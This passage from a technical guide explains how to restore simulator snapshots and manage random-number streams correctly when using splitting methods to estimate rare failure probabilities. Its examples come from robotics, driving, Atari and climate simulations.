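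For example, suppose a toy solver halves the relative error in the acceleration at each iteration and stops once the error is below 10⁻⁸. Starting with an error of 100%, it stops after 27 iterations with an error of 7.5 × 10⁻⁹. From a warm start with an error of 0.1%, it stops after 17 iterations with an error of 7.6 × 10⁻⁹. Both answers are within the tolerance, but they differ at about the tenth decimal place.

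MuJoCo's contact problem has only one solution, so if the solver converges, starting it from a different point makes no perceptible difference to a single step. But contact amplifies small differences exponentially over subsequent steps, and the restored copy soon follows a visibly different trajectory. If the snapshot includes all the integration state, the next state after a restore is bit-for-bit identical, but MuJoCo guarantees this only within one version of the engine.

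The warm start matters more when the user limits the number of solver iterations, as users of MJX, MuJoCo's GPU version, sometimes do. If the toy solver always stops after five iterations, its error is about 0.003% with the warm start and about 3% without it. A copy that resumed without the saved accelerations would then take its first step with noticeably wrong contact forces. Switching warm starts off for every episode also avoids the problem, because the solver then never uses the previous accelerations. With MuJoCo's default solver, which usually needs two or three iterations, this often slows the simulation only slightly.

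The integration state is enough unless the scene contains sleeping bodies. To save computing time, MuJoCo can stop simulating objects that have come to rest until something disturbs them. According to the documentation, only a copy of the entire workspace preserves which bodies are asleep, and restoring a smaller snapshot wakes them. A pile of boxes at rest on the floor will probably settle again. But MuJoCo also allows a scene to begin with bodies asleep in mid-air, and those would fall as soon as the program restored the snapshot.

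Even a copy of the whole workspace excludes `mjModel`. Many robot tests draw a new mass or friction coefficient for each episode and write it into the model. Parallel MuJoCo runs usually share one model, so a copy could resume with another episode's friction. This would be the same kind of error as in the latched-fault example.

MuJoCo also resets the state automatically and raises a warning when a position, velocity or acceleration becomes invalid or too large. A program that ignores the warning would keep scoring the episode after it had jumped back to its starting pose, and might save snapshots from it. Such numerical problems are likely in violent collisions, which are often the failures under study.

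### Two kinds of snapshot in Genesis World

Genesis World, a newer robotics simulator, makes a similar distinction. Its *Checkpoints and simulation state* describes a SimState, which holds positions, velocities and the other fields that each solver advances, and a checkpoint, which holds everything that one step reads from the step before. For rigid bodies, a checkpoint adds control inputs, contacts, the last solution for the constraint forces and warm-start data. A scene restored from a checkpoint continues bit for bit as the original did. A SimState is faster and is meant mainly for starting new training episodes.

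Restoring a SimState has two side effects that could badly distort a splitting estimate. It sets simulated time to zero, so a car scripted to cut in at 0.6 seconds may do so a second time. It also makes the restored state the scene's new initial state, so a program that restores a near miss and later calls `reset()` to begin a fresh episode will start from the near miss instead. Such episodes would all start at the first level, so if the true probability p₁ of reaching that level is 0.1, the estimate would be ten times too high.

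Restoring a checkpoint sets the simulated time correctly but restarts the sensors, which lose any data from before the snapshot. A simulated camera that delivers images 0.1 seconds late would therefore have no earlier image to deliver. A test that includes such a sensor has to save the sensor's buffer separately.

Genesis World can also record a frame at every step and resume from any of them, which suits adaptive splitting. By default, it stores exact frames if each is at most 4 mebibytes. Otherwise, it stores minimal frames and recalculates the rest of the state when it resumes. A state restored from a minimal frame may differ from the original in the last bits. Its contacts for hibernating bodies also come from whatever the scene contained before the jump, which could be a different arrangement after a switch between episodes. The default file limit of 2 gibibytes holds only 512 uncompressed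 4-mebibyte frames, so long episodes may need a higher limit or fewer recorded steps.

### Contact state that PhysX cannot save

PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine, keeps internal information about touching bodies over several steps. It cannot write this information to USD, the scene format used by NVIDIA's Omniverse simulation platform, or recover it from there. If a program saves a scene to USD while bodies are touching and then resumes it, the result may therefore differ from the original run.

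The limitation appears in an older, undated NVIDIA page, *PhysX Limitations*, and in the NVIDIA documentation for version 107.3. *Known Physics Limitations* still lists it for version 110.0, with the same advice to restart the simulation from the beginning. According to *Migrating From PhysX SDK 5.1 to 5.2*, NVIDIA had earlier cut back PhysX's own save formats, and USD replaced the XML format, which could be used to load a dump of the physics state back into the engine. NVIDIA announced that Isaac Sim 6.0, the robot simulator that uses version 110.0, can also run on another engine, Newton. The listed limitation concerns only PhysX, so an analyst using Newton would need to test its snapshots separately.

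Jolt, a physics engine for games, can save contact information. Jolt Physics' *StateRecorder.h File Reference* lists global data, bodies, contacts and constraints as separate options for saving state. But Jolt saves only what the simulation itself changes, so the user must save settings such as friction and bounciness separately if they vary between episodes.

Analysts using PhysX can work around the problem in a few ways. NVIDIA advises rerunning the episode from its start, which can work for rigid bodies because, as Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism* reports, their results are identical on the same hardware and software version. If the physics runs on the CPU, copying the whole process should also copy the contact information. Moving the levels to moments without contact may work for a flying drone, but is unlikely to work for a walking robot or a hand holding something.

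A restored scene can also contain readings from before the restore. Isaac Lab's *Known Issues* warns that resetting an environment does not immediately update camera images, lidar points, contact readings or the positions of linked robot parts. If a program computes the score from these old values right after a restore, it could record a crossing from a different run.

### A standard interface with optional snapshots

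Engineers often build a simulation from parts made with different tools, such as an engine model from one supplier and a brake controller from another. The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) is a standard for connecting these parts, each packaged as a functional mock-up unit (FMU). In FMI version 3, the Modelica Association defines functions for getting an FMU's state, restoring it, and converting it to a form that the program can write to disk.

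Ordinary simulations that follow the standard also need these functions. When the outputs of two units depend on each other, the main program may have to repeat a time step until the values agree, and it must restore each unit's state before each repeat. Splitting uses the same operation but keeps the snapshot for longer.

Support for FMI's functions for saving and restoring state is optional. The Modelica Association's *FMI Profiles*, a non-binding draft guide, proposes seven sets of features for different uses. Four require a unit to save and restore its state during a run, and three of those also require it to write the state to disk. The sets for basic simulation, sensor simulation and tests with real hardware require neither. A driving test that uses a unit from the sensor set may therefore be unable to rewind the sensor, even if every other part supports snapshots. In tests with real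 hardware, the computer under test has its own memory, which FMI cannot restore.

An analyst can check whether a unit's state can be saved and restored before running anything, by reading two flags in the unit's description file, `canGetAndSetFMUState` and `canSerializeFMUState`. Their values may depend on a single export setting. In Simulink, for example, the user has to tick a box in the advanced options, according to MathWorks. The flags don't cover the program that connects the units, so a snapshot of the whole system also needs that program's clock, the values in transit between units, and the state of any numerical method that the program itself runs.

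### Driving simulators and game engines

In a game engine, physics is one of several systems that change during an episode. Users of Godot Rapier, a deterministic physics add-on for the Godot engine, must keep the scene, input and scripts synchronized with the physics themselves. If a script holds a countdown to a door opening, restoring only the physics returns the door to its earlier position but does not reset the countdown.

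CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, runs on the Unreal game engine. Its world snapshot records the actors' positions and motion for programs to read, but CARLA cannot resume from it. To rebuild a scene, the user sets each actor's position, orientation and velocity separately. According to CARLA's *Python API reference*, a new angular velocity takes effect only two frames later, and the forces in that physics step then alter it. At 20 frames per second, a restored car that had been spinning would lack the correct angular velocity for the first 0.1 seconds. Setting these values also does not restore wheel speeds, suspension or the plans of simulated drivers.

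Since version 0.9.13, CARLA has destroyed a vehicle's internal PhysX state when the user switches off its physics, so freezing a car this way while rearranging the scene can lose state that the restore needs. According to CARLA's *Releases*, version 0.10.0 made a larger change by replacing PhysX with Unreal's own engine, Chaos. A restore procedure that worked with one engine therefore needs testing again with the other. CARLA's results can also vary from run to run, so the effects of an incomplete restore may be mistaken for ordinary variation.

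The traffic simulator SUMO can save and load its state, but one of its developers confirmed two complications to Stefano Bonasera in a 2023 exchange on its mailing list, *Identical env states*. The saved state holds vehicle positions at the beginning of a time step, while all other outputs give positions at the end. With a one-second step, a car travelling at 30 metres per second would appear 30 metres out of place. Loading a state also cancels all subscriptions (standing requests for data), so a scoring program that relies on them must renew them.

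### Harmless and harmful losses

Splitting depends only on the probabilities of what happens after a restore, so random noise in the simulation can make a tiny error in the restored state irrelevant.

With normally distributed noise, a small restore error leaves the failure probability almost unchanged, even though the restored trajectory may look completely different from the original after a few seconds. Suppose a restore shifts a position by δ, and the next step adds noise with standard deviation σ to that position. The shift can change the probability of any later event by at most about δ/(σ√(2π)). If δ is 10⁻¹⁰ metres and σ is 1 millimetre, this limit is 4 × 10⁻⁸. In the one-in-a-million example, an episode at the first level still has a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing, so even there the relative error is at most 0.4%.

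The bound requires noise in the quantity that the restore changed, at about the time of the change. Sensor noise affects a robot's sensor readings but does not move the cup in its hand, so a restore that shifts the cup by a centimetre could still make it slip. Noise also does not help with state that takes only a few values, such as a switch or a counter.

Losing contact information can cause a larger error. Suppose that each restore makes a robot drop an object with probability 0.02, and that a drop counts as reaching the next level. If the true chance of reaching that level is 0.1, the program measures

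0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118.

A run with six levels restores episodes at five of them. If each restore inflates the estimate by the same factor of 1.18, the final estimate is 1.18⁵, or about 2.3, times too high. An extreme case can occur in MuJoCo if the robot holds the object with a constraint that can be switched on and off. A snapshot of the full physics state does not record whether the constraint is on, so the restored copy may drop the object every time.

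A lost delay buffer has a more predictable effect. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its brakes respond 0.1 seconds after each command. When it reaches the level, it has been sending brake commands for 0.1 seconds, so the brakes are about to act. If the restore empties the buffer, they act 0.1 seconds later and the car stops 2 metres further on. If the level represents a near miss with a pedestrian, those 2 metres could turn most of the safe continuations into collisions.

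### A two-part acceptance test

The first part checks whether a restored episode repeats the original when both use the same random numbers:

1. Run an episode to an awkward moment, for example while bodies are touching or a delayed command is waiting. Save the snapshot and the state of the random-number generators.
2. Continue to the end of the episode, and record the physical state, observations, actions, score and final verdict.
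3. Run an unrelated episode in the same program.
4. Restore the snapshot and the generators, continue to the end again, and compare every recorded value.
5. Do the same in a freshly started program.

The unrelated episode is needed because an omitted variable may still hold the right value if nothing has changed it since the save. A fresh program gives omitted variables their default values, which exposes different mistakes. Continuing to the end matters because a wrong step counter may have no effect until the time limit.

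MagBotSim's *Restoring the MuJoCo State*, a guide to a set of robot environments, uses a weaker check, which restores a saved state, reads it back and tests whether the two sets of numbers are nearly equal. Like the matching digests described earlier, this check cannot detect state that was left out of the save. The guide does save the full integration state, and it includes a reminder to reset the random generators separately.

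A mismatch after restoring a snapshot can come from an incomplete snapshot or from the simulator itself. Running the same episode twice from the start, without saving anything, tests whether the simulator is reproducible. If those runs also differ, it is not, and an exact comparison is impossible. If they agree, the pattern of the mismatch gives a clue to its cause. A difference that begins in the last digits and grows smoothly suggests that the solver's starting point was not restored, while a sudden jump suggests a missing contact, command or timer.

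The second part is the comparison of frequencies described earlier. It is needed even if the first part gives a perfect result, because the code that gives copies new random numbers may have its own faults. In this part, the program also lets each original continue from the level, so that restored and uninterrupted episodes start from the same states.

Small errors need many episodes. If q and r are the two groups' true probabilities of reaching the next level, and the groups are independent, a test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference when each group has about

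n = 7.85 × [q(1 − q) + r(1 − r)] / (q − r)²

episodes. For the robot that sometimes drops its object, q = 0.1 and r = 0.118, which gives about 4,700. If only one episode in ten reaches the level, collecting that many snapshots takes 47,000 episodes, more than the 32,400 partial episodes in the splitting estimate itself.

Restoring each copy several times greatly reduces the number of episodes the test needs. Suppose the program saves and restores the copy ten times on its way to the next level, without branching it. The chance of at least one drop rises to about 18%, and the chance of reaching the next level rises to about 0.26, so about 80 episodes per group are enough. This works for errors that can occur afresh at each restore. If the error is that restoring clears a fault, later restores add no further effect after the first, and the analyst needs the larger sample.

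## Random numbers after a copy is made

The exact comparison in the acceptance test works only if the program restores the random-number generators along with the rest of the state. For branching, however, each copy needs a different generator state. A generator's internal state fixes every number it will produce, so copies that resume with the same generator state all repeat one continuation. *A gentle introduction to the non-equilibrium physics of trajectories* (2020) states that weighted ensemble simulation, a relative of splitting used in chemistry, needs random dynamics because "otherwise child trajectories will evolve identically".

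A snapshot can meet the definition of the full state with or without the random number generator. If it includes the generator, the rest of the episode is already determined. If it omits the generator and each copy receives a new one, the rest of the episode is random, with the probabilities that splitting needs. Replacing the generator is a redraw, like redrawing the remaining repair time in the earlier example, but it needs no correction for elapsed time because a good generator's past output gives no usable information about what comes next.

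Giving a copy a new random number generator affects only the numbers that the program has not yet drawn. Some simulators draw a whole episode's wind gusts or traffic arrivals at the start and then read them from a list. Copies of such a simulator stay identical, even with new generators, unless the program also redraws the unread part of the list. A friction coefficient drawn at the start, however, already affects the episode, so every copy must keep it.

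### Identical copies with fixed levels

Suppose that N episodes start, and that each one reaching a level continues as R copies, at each of the m − 1 levels before failure. If the copies are identical, they all do what the original would have done. An original that would have failed produces Rᵐ⁻¹ failures, and any other original produces none. If F of the originals would have failed, the estimate is

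(F × Rᵐ⁻¹) / (N × Rᵐ⁻¹) = F/N.

This is the crude Monte Carlo estimate from N episodes. Its mean is still p, but its variance is p(1 − p)/N, the same as without splitting.

Fixed effort gives the same result when every snapshot gets an equal number of continuations. Suppose n₁ of the N originals reach the first level, n₂ of those would reach the second, and so on. The measured fractions are then n₁/N, n₂/n₁, n₃/n₂, …, and their product again cancels to F/N.

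In the one-in-a-million example, a correct program with 5,400 continuations per level has a relative error of at least 10%. If the program instead starts 5,400 episodes and makes ten identical copies at each crossing, it still runs about 32,400 partial episodes on average, but they contain only 5,400 different histories. The relative error is then about 1,400%. About 995 of every 1,000 such studies would return zero, and the others would return at least 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, or 185 times the true value. The program makes about six times as many runs as crude Monte Carlo needs for the same information, although most of them cover only part of an episode.

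### Ten survivors and a hundred copies

Copies often share only some of their random numbers. Suppose that s snapshots each have R copies, and that each copy reaches the next level with probability q. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two copies of the same snapshot. If different snapshots' copies are independent, the variance of the fraction that succeeds is

q(1 − q)/(sR) × [1 + (R − 1)ρ].

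The first factor is the variance for sR independent runs. The bracket adds the covariance between each copy and the other R − 1 copies in its family.

Suppose that 10 survivors are copied 10 times each, and that a simulated car reaches the next level only if a gust of wind hits it, with probability 0.2, and it detects another vehicle late, with probability 0.5. The two events are independent, so the probability of reaching the next level is q = 0.1 from each of the ten snapshots.

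Let h be a copy's chance of reaching the level once the shared random numbers are known. Then ρ is the variance of h divided by q(1 − q). If the copies share the gust, h is 0.5 with probability 0.2 and zero otherwise. Its variance is 0.2 × 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.04, so ρ = 0.04/0.09 = 4/9.

| What the copies of one snapshot share | ρ | Variance of the fraction | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent runs | Chance that no copy succeeds |
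|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.030 | 100 | 0.003% |
| Detection noise | 1/9 | 0.0018 | 0.042 | 50 | 0.3% |
| Wind | 4/9 | 0.0045 | 0.067 | 20 | 11% |
| Everything | 1 | 0.0090 | 0.095 | 10 | 35% |

Using the same random wind in every copy does more damage than using the same detection noise, because the gust is the rarer event and affects the outcome more. If all 100 copies used one random sequence, they would succeed or fail together, and the stage would give no more information than a single run.

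Even a correct program usually produces some correlation, because some snapshots are more dangerous than others. The mix of snapshots in the first section raised the variance by 81%, which corresponds to ρ = 0.09.

Success counts can vary more than expected because the snapshots differ or because the copies share random numbers. An analyst can separate these causes by restoring a single snapshot many times, in batches of ten copies, and counting the successes in each batch. If the counts still vary more than a binomial distribution allows, the copies in a batch are sharing random numbers.

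An analyst comparing two policies may deliberately run both with the same random numbers, so that much of the noise cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. Splitting averages the results of its copies, so sharing random numbers between them cancels none of the noise.

### Ties in the adaptive version

In the adaptive version, an identical copy repeats its parent to the end and gets the same highest score, so no copy can beat the best of the original n episodes. As the level rises through the original scores, copies of the survivors replace the episodes that fall below it. After at most n − 1 rounds, every episode is a copy of the best original. The run then goes extinct and returns zero, unless some original had already failed.

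The theorem by Bréhier and colleagues still applies here. If the generator's state counts as part of the simulator's state, each episode is random only in its starting point, which the theorem allows. The average estimate is therefore still p, provided the program handles ties correctly, and again only the variance gets worse.

To handle ties correctly, a program discards every episode that ties at the level and counts all of them in the weight. Walter (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables*, derives the correct weight factor for two kinds of program. If a replacement must score strictly above the level, the factor is 1 − r/N, where r is the number of the N episodes that tie. If a replacement may equal the level, the same score can come up repeatedly, and the factor is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + r), where r is the total number of times it comes up.

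The usual formula for continuous scores multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N for each discarded episode. If N = 100 and half the episodes tie for the lowest score, a program that requires strictly higher scores should multiply by 0.5, but this formula gives 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.61. A program that accepts equal scores would discard about 100 episodes before none were left at the tied score, and the formula would give 0.37.

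Walter also proposes adding an independent uniform random number to make the score continuous, which restores the usual formula and its variance. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, also use auxiliary uniform numbers to order tied samples. These methods suit scores that take only a few values, but they cannot fix the problem of identical copies, because they work only if a replacement has some chance of scoring higher. Random tie-breaking would even hide the problem, because the program would keep replacing one episode with itself instead of going extinct. The estimate would then shrink towards zero until the program reached its limit on rounds.

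Sharing random numbers between episodes can also bias the adaptive estimate. Suppose a score of 2 means failure and the program runs two episodes, each decided by a coin toss. The first stays at 0 on tails and jumps to 2 on heads. The second always reaches 1, then stays there on tails and continues to 2 on heads. The true failure probability is 0.5, and the estimate averages exactly 0.5 when each episode has its own coin toss.

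Now suppose one coin toss determines the outcome of both episodes. On heads, both fail and the estimate is 1. On tails, the program discards the first episode, halves the estimate, and restarts a copy of the second from 1 with a new coin. Half the time the copy also stays at 1, and the run goes extinct. Otherwise the copy fails, the program discards the episode that stayed at 1, and the estimate is 1/4. The average on tails is therefore 1/8, and the overall average is (1 + 1/8)/2, or about 0.56. The error arises because the first episode's tails already determines the second episode's outcome, while the program treats that outcome as still random.

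### How copies come to share random numbers

The simplest mistake is to give every copy the same new seed. If the program chooses that seed at random for each stage, a fixed-level estimate is still right on average, but adding copies barely reduces its variance. If the seed is a constant in the code, such as 42, the stage measures the chance of reaching the next level under one noise sequence. The estimate then converges to the wrong number, and repeating the whole study does not correct the error.

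Copies that start close together can get the same seed if it is taken from the clock. A clock that counts whole seconds gives the same seed to every copy launched within the same second. A millisecond clock is better but still inadequate. If 100 copies start at random moments within one second, about five pairs share a seed on average, and the chance that all the seeds differ is about 0.6%.

Copying a process with `fork` also copies its random number generators, so the children produce identical futures unless each one reseeds every generator. A more complete copying method copies more generators, so the program has to reseed more of them.

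If the policy and the simulator share a global generator, one extra draw by a new version of the policy changes all the simulator's later noise. If several threads draw from the generator, the order of their draws depends on their timing, and the run is no longer reproducible. The sharing itself doesn't distort the estimate, because successive numbers from one good generator are independent whichever part of the program uses them.

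The splitting program may use the same global generator as the simulator to choose which survivor to copy. If restoring a snapshot rewinds this generator, the program may make the same choice after every restore. It therefore needs to choose survivors with a generator that no snapshot includes.

Libraries can also have their own generators. Python, NumPy and PyTorch each have one, and seeding one does not seed the others. If copies run one after another in the same process, an overlooked generator continues from where it stopped and gives each copy different numbers. If each copy runs in a new process, the overlooked generator may start from the same default seed every time, and the copies then share part of their noise, as in the middle rows of the table.

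### MuJoCo's former sensor noise

An older edition of MuJoCo's manual describes its simulations as deterministic except for optional sensor noise, which the engine drew from the C language's global `rand()` function. Standard C has a function to seed this generator but none to read its state, so a snapshot of MuJoCo's workspace could not include it.

The model compiler also seeded the generator with 123 to draw random dots for surface textures. If a program reloaded the model for each copy without reseeding afterwards, every copy would have had the same sequence of sensor noise. Changing a texture could also change the noise.

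MuJoCo removed this feature in version 3.1.4, in April 2024. The reasons given in its *Changelog* include that the feature had no seeding mechanism, that it was not thread-safe, and the view that adding noise is the user's responsibility. The current manual describes the simulations as deterministic without exception, and none of the layers of state it lists contains a random number generator.

Model files can still specify a standard deviation for each sensor's noise, but MuJoCo no longer adds the noise itself and only stores the value for the user's own code. An old test that relied on MuJoCo to add the noise would therefore run with noiseless sensors in a newer version. If sensor noise was the only source of randomness, all copies of a snapshot would also run identically, even if the program reseeded them.

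### The Atari interface's choice

The Arcade Learning Environment, the usual research interface to Atari games, includes an emulator whose snapshots can include or omit the state of the random-number generator. The original console had no outside source of randomness, so the interface adds some. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* gives the default: at each frame, the emulator has a 0.25 chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's new one.

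In Farama Foundation's *Source code for shimmy.atari_env*, a Python wrapper for the emulator, the save function is `clone_state(include_rng=False)`. The default leaves out the random number generator, which suits branching, while setting the option to true suits the exact comparison in the acceptance test. Including the generator also makes the saved state much larger. Docs.rs' *ale-sys 0.1.2*, which contains older source code for the interface, uses a Mersenne Twister, and the standard version of that generator has about 2,500 bytes of state, nearly 20 times the console's working memory.

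Copies can still have identical futures when the random number generator is left out of the copied state. This happens when they run in separate emulators that all started with the same seed, because they then receive the same random numbers. Copies that run in turn in one emulator receive different numbers, since each continues the generator from where the last copy stopped.

A program has to reseed before it restores a saved state, because the wrapper's seed function also reloads the game. If it restored a near miss first and then reseeded, it would lose the near miss and continue from a newly loaded game.

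The wrapper has a second generator, from NumPy, which the emulator's snapshot never includes. The wrapper uses it to draw the number of frames per action if the user asks for that number to be random. An exact comparison will then fail even with `include_rng=True`, unless the program saves the NumPy generator too. The wrapper derives both generators' seeds from one number supplied by the user, so a new seed for each copy changes both.

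Even with different random numbers, two copies may stay identical for a while. Repeating the previous action has no effect when the agent would have chosen it anyway. When the agent changes its action, the change takes effect at once with probability 0.75, one frame late with probability 0.1875, and so on. Two copies have the same delay about 60% of the time. The chance that they respond identically to ten changes of action is about 0.6%, but if the snapshot is taken only two changes before a failure, the chance that they respond identically to both is 36%. Levels close to the failure can therefore produce strongly correlated copies even when the program has no bugs.

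### A separate stream for each copy

The usual remedy is to calculate each copy's seed from a master seed, the stage, the parent's number and the copy's number. The program should mix these with a hash function, which turns similar inputs into unrelated outputs. Simply adding them is unsafe because different copies can get the same seed. For example, if the seed is the parent's number plus the copy's number, copy 3 of parent 12 has the same seed as copy 2 of parent 13. NumPy's `SeedSequence`, which the Atari wrapper uses for its two seeds, mixes its inputs in this way.

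In fixed splitting, one copy of each snapshot can keep the original generator, as long as the others receive new ones. In adaptive splitting, every copy needs a new generator, because the parent has already run to its end with the original one and a copy that kept it would only repeat that run.

Another approach uses a software package that Pierre L'Ecuyer and colleagues published in 2002. The package divides one very long random sequence into streams whose starting points are 2¹²⁷ numbers apart, and each stream into substreams of 2⁷⁶ numbers. A program can give each copy the next unused substream. A copy using a billion numbers per second would take more than two million years to use up its substream and start on the next copy's.

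Counter-based generators, which John Salmon and colleagues described in 2011, have almost no state. They calculate each random number from a key and a counter, without needing the previous number. The key can identify the copy, and the counter can combine the time step with the draw's position within that step. This suits GPUs running thousands of copies at once, because no copy has to wait for another or store a large generator state.

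In JAX, the numerical library on which Brax and Waymax run, every random function takes a key as an explicit input. The same key always gives the same number, so a program creates new keys by splitting an old one or by mixing in an integer, such as the copy's number. The state that these simulators return may contain a key. If it does, a program that starts ten episodes from copies of that state must first replace the key in each copy, or the episodes will be identical.

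WESTPA, a program for weighted ensemble simulation, supplies random numbers from outside the simulator. *Reducing Weighted Ensemble Variance With Optimal Trajectory Management* (2025) describes the weighted ensemble method. The program divides the possible states into bins, runs each trajectory independently for a short interval, then splits trajectories in bins that have too few and prunes them in bins that have too many. When WESTPA calls an external simulator, each interval of each trajectory is a separate run, called a segment.

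According to WESTPA's *Setup*, each segment's script receives random integers of 16, 32, 64 and 128 bits, along with the iteration number, the segment's number and its parent's number. The user's script has to pass one of the random integers to the simulator as its seed. If the simulator instead reads a fixed seed from its input file, the children of one parent will all be identical.

Larger integer seeds make it less likely that two continuations share a seed. A stage with 5,400 continuations and 16-bit seeds would contain about 220 pairs with the same seed. With 64-bit seeds, the chance of even one such pair is below one in a trillion.

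### Logging the seeds

A branched run can still be reproducible when every copy gets new random numbers, provided that the program logs the parent's number, the step at which the copy started, and the new seed for each continuation. In a six-level run, a failed episode consists of an original segment and five continuations, so six seeds and five switching points identify its whole history. The analyst can use them to rerun that failure if the simulator is reproducible.

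At 20 bytes per continuation, such a log takes about 650 kilobytes for the 32,400 runs of the one-in-a-million example, far less than most sets of snapshots. If the program calculates the seeds from identifiers, it can store the master seed and omit the others.

The identifiers must not depend on the order in which parallel runs finish. If copies are numbered in that order, a change in the computer's load could change their numbers and give their descendants different seeds. Numbering each copy by its parent and its place among the parent's copies avoids this. The program also has to sort the finished runs into a fixed order before it chooses survivors, because the same random number could select a different episode if the list were in a different order.

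## Deterministic simulators and deterministic policies

Reseeding separates copies only if the simulator draws random numbers after the copy is made. Some simulators have no randomness after the start. If the policy is also deterministic, like a neural network that always takes its highest-valued action, the starting conditions determine the whole episode and every copy repeats its parent's trajectory.

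The failure probability is then a statement about starting conditions alone:

p = P(X₀ ∈ F),

where X₀ is the random starting state and F is the set of starting states that lead to failure. Giardina, Kurchan and colleagues (2011), in *Simulating rare events in dynamical processes*, make the same point about deterministic systems in general. At any later moment, an episode's chance of failing is either 0 or 1. The Markov property still holds, so splitting remains correct on average, but as with copies that share a seed, it gives no more information than crude Monte Carlo. To gain anything, the analyst has to apply splitting to the starting conditions themselves or add randomness.

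### Where chance enters an agent test

Most agent tests have several possible sources of randomness, and copies can redraw only some of them:

| Source of chance | Example | What a copy can redraw after a level |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | Road friction, positions of vehicles | Nothing |
| Disturbances | Gusts of wind | Later gusts |
| Sensors | Missed detections | Later errors, but not a latched fault |
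| Other actors | A simulated driver who changes lanes at random | Later decisions, unless a script fixed them at the start |
| The policy | An agent that samples its actions | Later actions |

Innes and Ramamoorthy's driving test had a fixed start and only sensor noise, so with perfect sensors every episode would have been identical.

A test can depend heavily on its starting conditions even when there is plenty of noise later. Suppose a car fails only if the road is icy and a strong gust then hits it. The program sets the road condition at the start, with probability 0.001 of ice, and the gust also has probability 0.001. Splitting can give each icy episode many chances of a gust, but it cannot produce more icy roads. Only about five of 5,400 starts are icy, and that number alone varies by about 43% from one study to the next.

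In the original Atari interface, each game started in the same state and the agent's actions then determined everything, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017). A deterministic policy therefore had one possible episode, and a single run would show whether it failed. Some researchers varied the start by making the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, from 0 to k. If k is 30, a deterministic policy has at most 31 different episodes, and running them all gives its exact failure probability.

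### Small kicks in climate models

Climate scientists face this problem because most climate models are deterministic, or contain randomness that does not directly affect large weather systems. They usually change each copy's state very slightly after cloning. Weather is chaotic, so these small differences grow exponentially and the copies eventually follow different paths.

Wouters and Bouchet (2015), in *Rare event computation in deterministic chaotic systems using genealogical particle analysis*, tested the remedy on the Lorenz '96 model, a toy atmosphere. They used 32 variables arranged in a ring, which change according to

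dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ₋₁(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂) − xᵢ + 256.

Wouters and Bouchet used genealogical particle analysis, a relative of splitting that has no levels. It stops all trajectories at set times, then clones or removes each one according to how much its energy has changed. The rare event was a high energy after 1.27 time units, where energy is half the average of the squared variables. They ran 1,000 trajectories with 64 of these selection steps, and added a normally distributed random number with standard deviation 0.1 to every variable of each clone. At the energies of interest, around 1,800, the variables have a typical size of 60, so the standard deviation was about 0.2% of that size.

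For a threshold near 1,800, the paper reports a relative error of about 0.05, against 0.5 for crude Monte Carlo, which would need 100 times as many runs to match it. This factor is only a rough guide, because the paper also estimates the probability of exceeding 1,785 at about 4 × 10⁻⁵. At that probability, 1,000 crude runs would have a relative error of about 5, and reaching 0.5 would take 100,000 runs.

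The kick adds its own error. To check its size, Wouters and Bouchet ran 10,000 ordinary trajectories with kicks at the selection times but no cloning or removal. For energies above 1,600, kicks smaller than 0.87 had no significant effect on the probabilities. They also repeated the cloning runs with the kick reduced from 0.1 to 0.05, and the estimates stayed consistent. They advise every user of the method to repeat the estimate with progressively weaker noise.

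An alternative is to add weak noise to every trajectory at every moment, as Tailleur and Kurchan (2007) did in *Probing rare physical trajectories with Lyapunov weighted dynamics*. Copies and originals then follow the same probabilities, so splitting is exact for the slightly noisy model, and it remains only to determine how far that model differs from the noiseless one. Perturbing only the clones violates the requirement that copies continue as the original would have. Wouters and Bouchet acknowledge that this approach is harder to analyse, because the effects of the perturbations and the cloning mix, but chose it because it is simpler to compute.

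### Heat waves and the size of the error

*Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models using a large deviation algorithm* (Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet, 2017) applies the method to Plasim, a climate model with about 100,000 variables, run in permanent summer. The paper estimates how often the average temperature over Western Europe stays far above normal for 90 days. Every 8 days, the program clones the warmer trajectories, removes the cooler ones and changes the surface pressure in the clones by a relative amount of about 7.5 × 10⁻⁵.

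A preliminary check with 128 trajectories of 800 days and mild selection gave results at least as good as those of a 1,000-year ordinary simulation, with less than a third of the computation. For the extreme heat waves, Ragone and colleagues made six runs of 512 trajectories, each 128 days long. Together these took about 1,100 simulated years and gave return times (average waits between events) of up to 10⁶ to 10⁷ years. The 1,000-year simulation contained one 90-day heat wave more than 2 °C above normal, while the run with the strongest selection contained several hundred. Many of those share ancestors, so they carry less information than several hundred independent heat waves would.

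The argument that the kicks are harmless relies on linear response theory. In a sufficiently chaotic system with many variables, a small perturbation should change long-run statistics roughly in proportion to its size. Ragone and colleagues therefore expect an error of about the size of the perturbation, far below the sampling error, which is typically a few per cent for 512 trajectories.

The probability of a rare event can be more sensitive than an average, but the difference is manageable when the distribution is smooth. If a quantity is normally distributed, shifting its mean by 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ standard deviations changes the chance of exceeding five standard deviations by about 0.04%. If the shifts from all 16 selections in a run added up, the change would be about 0.6%.

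The direct evidence is limited to return times of about 10 to 300 years, where the cloning runs agree with the ordinary simulation. At longer return times, the 1,000-year simulation has too few events for comparison. Finkel and O'Gorman (2025), in *Rare event sampling for moving targets*, call it an untested conjecture that what is perturbed does not matter as long as the perturbation is small.

### How long copies take to separate

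In a chaotic system, a small distance d between two copies grows to about d × e^(λt) after time t, where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate of exponential growth. The copies reach a useful distance D after

t = ln(D/d)/λ.

In a simulated robot with λ = 2 per second, a kick of 1 micrometre grows to 1 centimetre in ln(10,000)/2, or about 4.6 seconds. If the robot falls one second after reaching the level, the copies will be only about 7 micrometres apart by then, and all of them will fall.

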